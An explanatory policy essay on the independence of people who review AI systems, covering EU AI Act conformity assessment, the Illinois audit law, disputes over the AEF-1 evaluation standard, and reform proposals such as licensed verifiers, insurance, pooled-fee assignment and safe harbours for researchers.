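*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible uses and effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. This may be because they knew more, or because people who like AI are more likely to make a career of it. The study also surveyed the general public rather than people affected by a particular system.

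Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied a situation closer to the one in Amsterdam. They ran three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, participants imagined AI systems that would decide welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people, and marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the United States, people on benefits scored an average of 5.9 points lower than others, and in Britain 5.7 points lower.

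Those gaps are real but small. In Britain, the gap was only about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave errors slightly less weight than non-claimants did, so the gaps don't simply reflect greater concern about errors. Claimants also gave about half as much weight to speed, the main advantage that governments advertise.

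Dong and colleagues also asked people to predict the other group's answers. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 points in the British study, where they earned a few pence for each accurate prediction. Claimants in Britain predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Non-claimants who knew someone on benefits, or had once claimed other benefits themselves, did not predict noticeably better.

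Asking affected people does not produce a single verdict either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes research in which women rated the same AI responses as more toxic than men did, while Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in them than white and liberal participants did. A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose an answer is judged harmful by 20 per cent of raters in a group of 80 and 70 per cent in a group of 20. Only 30 of the 100 raters would object, so the answer would pass as harmless.

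Experts disagree with one another, so their ratings are not a fixed standard for measuring advocates' bias. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts who rated AI answers about mental health disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Their ratings of answers involving suicide differed from the average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suggest that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI should be.

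Advocates can also misjudge the people they speak for. Dong and colleagues warn that well-meaning people who are not on benefits may shape policy without realising that they misunderstand claimants' preferences. The Participation Council included welfare recipients, so it had better grounds to speak for them than a journalist or a digital-rights campaigner. But 15 people who volunteer for an advisory council may feel more strongly than the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers on welfare, and a survey of recipients would have shown more reliably what most of them wanted.

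## Rules and proposals for keeping reviewers independent

Advocates can condemn an AI system without meeting any independence rules, but their verdict has no legal force. Laws that rely on a reviewer's verdict usually restrict the reviewer's ties to the company. Most restrictions governments have adopted concern money. Companies generally still pick their reviewers, and few rules cover where reviewers used to work or hope to work next.

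### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products. Under Article 43, the vendor of a hiring tool checks its own quality controls and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the tool complies, with no outsider involved. The same procedure applies to software for scoring credit, marking exams and deciding welfare claims, and to every other stand-alone category on the Act's high-risk list except biometrics.

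Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, face a stricter rule. Makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that existing law requires for those products, which often involves a notified body too.

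Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the maker and the maker's competitors, and bars it from consulting work that could compromise its judgment. But the maker normally chooses the body and pays its fee, so the body's review is second-party under the strict definition. The main exception is for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority takes the notified body's place.

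No vendor has had to follow these procedures yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

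Different rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. An EU code of practice requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test these models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The code binds only developers that sign it.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's safety requirements.

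Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count. The audit clause doesn't limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer. It also sets no waiting period for people who move between the two, so an auditor could join the developer a week after signing the report. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which would presumably include a job offer they already had from the developer.

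Each developer writes the safety framework that its auditor judges it against, so the developer partly determines what the auditor checks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model completes 20 per cent of the tasks in a test of biological weapons knowledge. If its model scores 30 per cent and lacks the safeguards, a perfectly independent auditor would find that the developer had broken its promise. The same auditor would find the same model compliant if the developer had first raised the threshold to 40 per cent and published its reasons.

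Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking or require auditors to read documents on its premises. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the Act, also receives the redacted version, and so may have no more evidence than the public when deciding whether a redaction was justified.

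In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

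### What evaluators ask of AI companies

After several chief executives endorsed embedded evaluators in September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. The table compares the letter's demands with the two laws.

| | EU notified body | Illinois auditor | Evaluators' letter |
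|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The maker, with an exception for some public uses | The developer | The developer |
| Payment | The maker pays | The developer pays, but not according to the result | No payment or reward that depends on the findings |
| Other business | No consultancy that could compromise judgment | No financial interest in either direction | No other significant business |
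| Past and future jobs | No waiting period | No waiting period, but the report must disclose conflicts | No waiting period, but evaluators must disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Access | Training and test data, and the model if necessary | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The same as the company's own highly privileged staff |
| Publication | The assessment can stay private | A summary and a redacted report | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process |

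The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including vindictive lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It calls for each company to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, which would help readers judge how much a conclusion depends on who did the review. The letter has no legal force, and some signatories run organisations that would get the work. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics.

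Charnock and colleagues propose more detailed terms. A developer would have to give reasons for refusing an evaluator's request for information. Evaluators would report at least every three months and state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The proposal also includes a cooling-off period, but its purpose is to stop evaluators from taking one developer's secrets to another. Such a rule might restrict moves to a competitor but still let an evaluator take a job with the company they just reviewed.

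### The dispute over AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that METR and other organisations have adopted. It comes with a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

His first complaint is about jobs. AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under review or its direct competitors. That wording leaves out someone who resigned last month, recently finished a consulting contract, or is considering a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

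- METR's November study of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR answered "No" to the checklist's question on simultaneous employment.
- A former OpenAI consultant, whom OpenAI had credited as a contributor to its safety document for the GPT-4o model, later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's study of four companies, one of which was OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

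Bak-Coleman's point is that METR's "No" was the correct answer to the checklist question. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR appears to have volunteered information the checklist didn't require. The three examples concern the appearance of independence and aren't evidence that anyone's judgment changed, but readers can't allow for a tie they don't know about.

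AEF-1 bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The tie would give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI. Most independence rules ignore this kind of bias, but the EU's AI Act covers it for notified bodies.

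Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lax about personal relationships. In his hypothetical example, a co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

Defenders of looser rules usually argue that there are too few experts to exclude everyone with a tie. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff, but they consider the overlap itself a danger because people from the same circles may share the same blind spots. Suppose 40 people can assess advanced models. Ten have no ties to any developer, and the other 30 have each worked for one of three developers, ten for each. A rule against reviewing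 a former employer would leave 30 people for each developer. If the rule also excluded people who had worked for a competitor, only ten would remain.

Scarcity is therefore a good argument against strict exclusion, especially over ties to competitors, but not against disclosure, which removes nobody from the team. Reviewers with ties can also be given a limited role. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let experts with ties to a competing company discuss medical guidelines but not vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, an evaluator who is in talks about a job could run tests and leave a colleague to interpret the results.

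Disclosure does little to offset an evaluator's hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. Nearly every evaluator wants the company to invite them back, so disclosing this would not help readers distinguish one evaluator from another. The letter's protection against retaliation would help if a company punished a critic openly, but a company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason. Evaluators would have less to fear if they had long fixed terms or if someone other than the company assigned them.

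### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Reformers have proposed broader changes to how companies are reviewed. A reviewer's position can affect the question asked, the access given, the standard applied, how ambiguous evidence is read and what is published. Each proposal addresses some of these better than others.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI developers to state how much confidence their audits justify, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they would see more private information and look at the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for advanced developers in general and the second as a near-term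 goal for those closest to the state of the art.

This proposal mainly addresses access. Readers who saw that an audit was first-level would know not to treat it as an inspection of the whole company. Auditors would also choose their own measures and could widen the scope if they found something unexpected, so the company would have less control over what they examine. Standard reports would help with publication, although the public might still get only a summary or a redacted version.

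The main objection is that a level describes how much an auditor saw, not how generously the auditor interpreted it. Two auditors could read the same board minutes and disagree about whether a risk was acceptable, and the one the company pays has a reason to call it acceptable. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and companies in either direction. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but their proposal does not depend on it. The company also keeps partial control of the standard, since auditors would judge it against its own policies as well as regulations and industry practice.

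The proposal's backers have interests too. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Brundage's institute has received money from the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance, and from current and former employees of AI developers. An insurer would benefit if audits became common because audits would help it set prices.

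### Licensed verifiers competing for business

Under another proposal, a government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether AI systems achieve them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a competitive market in which developers choose to be checked in order to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition would keep their methods up to date.

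States have begun to adopt versions of this. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval a company can use as evidence in civil cases. They also list SB 813, a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status but doesn't require any developer to use them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed verifier every six months.

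If a government defined the required outcomes precisely, developers would no longer control the standard. But the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay the verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Competition among verifiers could make this worse. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one government-designated agency would go to another.

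Suppose each of five licensed verifiers has a 30 per cent chance of passing a developer's doubtful system. If they judge independently and the developer can try them one after another in private, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, even if none of them is biased. A public register of every assessment, including those the developer abandoned, would expose the refusals, much as registering drug trials exposes disappointing results.

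Licensing alone does not determine how verifiers interpret ambiguous evidence, because a regulator can revoke a licence after a scandal but can seldom prove that a close call was too generous. Verifiers' access to records and the publication of their findings depend on the licence's terms. A licence that lets verifiers demand records would help with both.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

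The Institute for Law and AI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless developers more. It would also have a reason not to overestimate the danger, because a developer it overcharged could switch to another insurer.

This is the most direct attempt to correct lenient readings of ambiguous evidence. It should also improve access, since an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that hides its records. But an insurer cares about the losses it may have to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that causes $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. An inspection costing $20 million would halve the chance. It would save the public an average of $250 million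 a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

The same problem arises with small harms that victims never discover. An insurer has no financial reason to look for hiring discrimination that will never lead to a claim, so it asks a narrower question than the public would. It also has little reason to publish what it finds, although outsiders could learn something from an unusually high premium if they could see it.

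Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies. With few past accidents to learn from, an insurer might also set a price by guesswork, which would not amount to a review.

### Pooled fees and assigned reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their reviewers. A law would make companies pay into a fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. An administrator independent of both the companies and the reviewers would assign a qualified reviewer to each company and pay for the work. A separate body would decide who was qualified and inspect a sample of the reviewers' assessments. The proposal combines assignment with checks on the reviewers' work, as the Gujarat experiment did.

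Other parts of the plan limit the company's influence over what reviewers test, what they can access and what gets published. Before they began, reviewers would write down what they intended to test and what evidence they needed. An arbitrator would settle disputes over records, and every assessment would produce a public statement of the result and its limits. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original reviewers could veto.

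Most of this needs legislation, because a voluntary fund lasts only as long as its contributors want it to. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board and cannot dismiss a member without the trustees' consent. Even so, the board relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

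A more basic objection is that the plan gives the administrator a great deal of power. Reviewers who depend on it for their next assignment will want to please it, and it could come under pressure from politicians, the industry or campaigners. It would also need to know enough about AI to match reviewers with systems. Assigning reviewers at random would reduce favouritism but might send an expert on classroom software to test a model's hacking skills.

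A government could avoid the fund by doing the reviews itself, as the UK AI Security Institute does when it tests models. Public reviewers have no client, but politicians control their budget, and New York's experience suggests that an agency without expertise or staff will miss violations. Kalkar and colleagues worry that salary caps would make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want.

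Both versions remove the financial reason for favouring a company, but reviewers could still favour it because they are friends with its staff or share its outlook. Changing who pays the reviewer also doesn't make a vague standard precise. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that reliable methods don't yet exist for some of the questions reviewers would face, and want reviewers to say so when they encounter one.

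### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

The remaining proposal would protect researchers who were neither hired by a company nor assigned by an administrator. To test a chatbot for dangerous answers, researchers have to ask it dangerous questions, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close their accounts or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise, in a law or in the company's own terms, that researchers who follow certain rules will not be punished for such testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours as a way to learn more than developers disclose.

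Under a safe harbour, researchers would choose what to test, and the company would have almost no control over publication because they sign no contract with a redaction clause. They also don't need the company to invite them back. But a safe harbour only protects the use of access people already have. It would not let anyone see training records or unreleased models, and companies could still limit what the public version reveals.

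The difficulty is deciding whom to protect. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be testing safeguards, and their messages may look identical to a real tester's. Brundage and colleagues would limit protection to good-faith work that follows established practices, and warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. But conditions that are too strict could exclude the people most likely to ask unwelcome questions. A university team can register its plans in advance and store its results securely, but a rejected job applicant who sends the same CV to a hiring tool under two names probably can't. Yet the applicant's simple test might uncover discrimination that the vendor's paid auditor never looked for.
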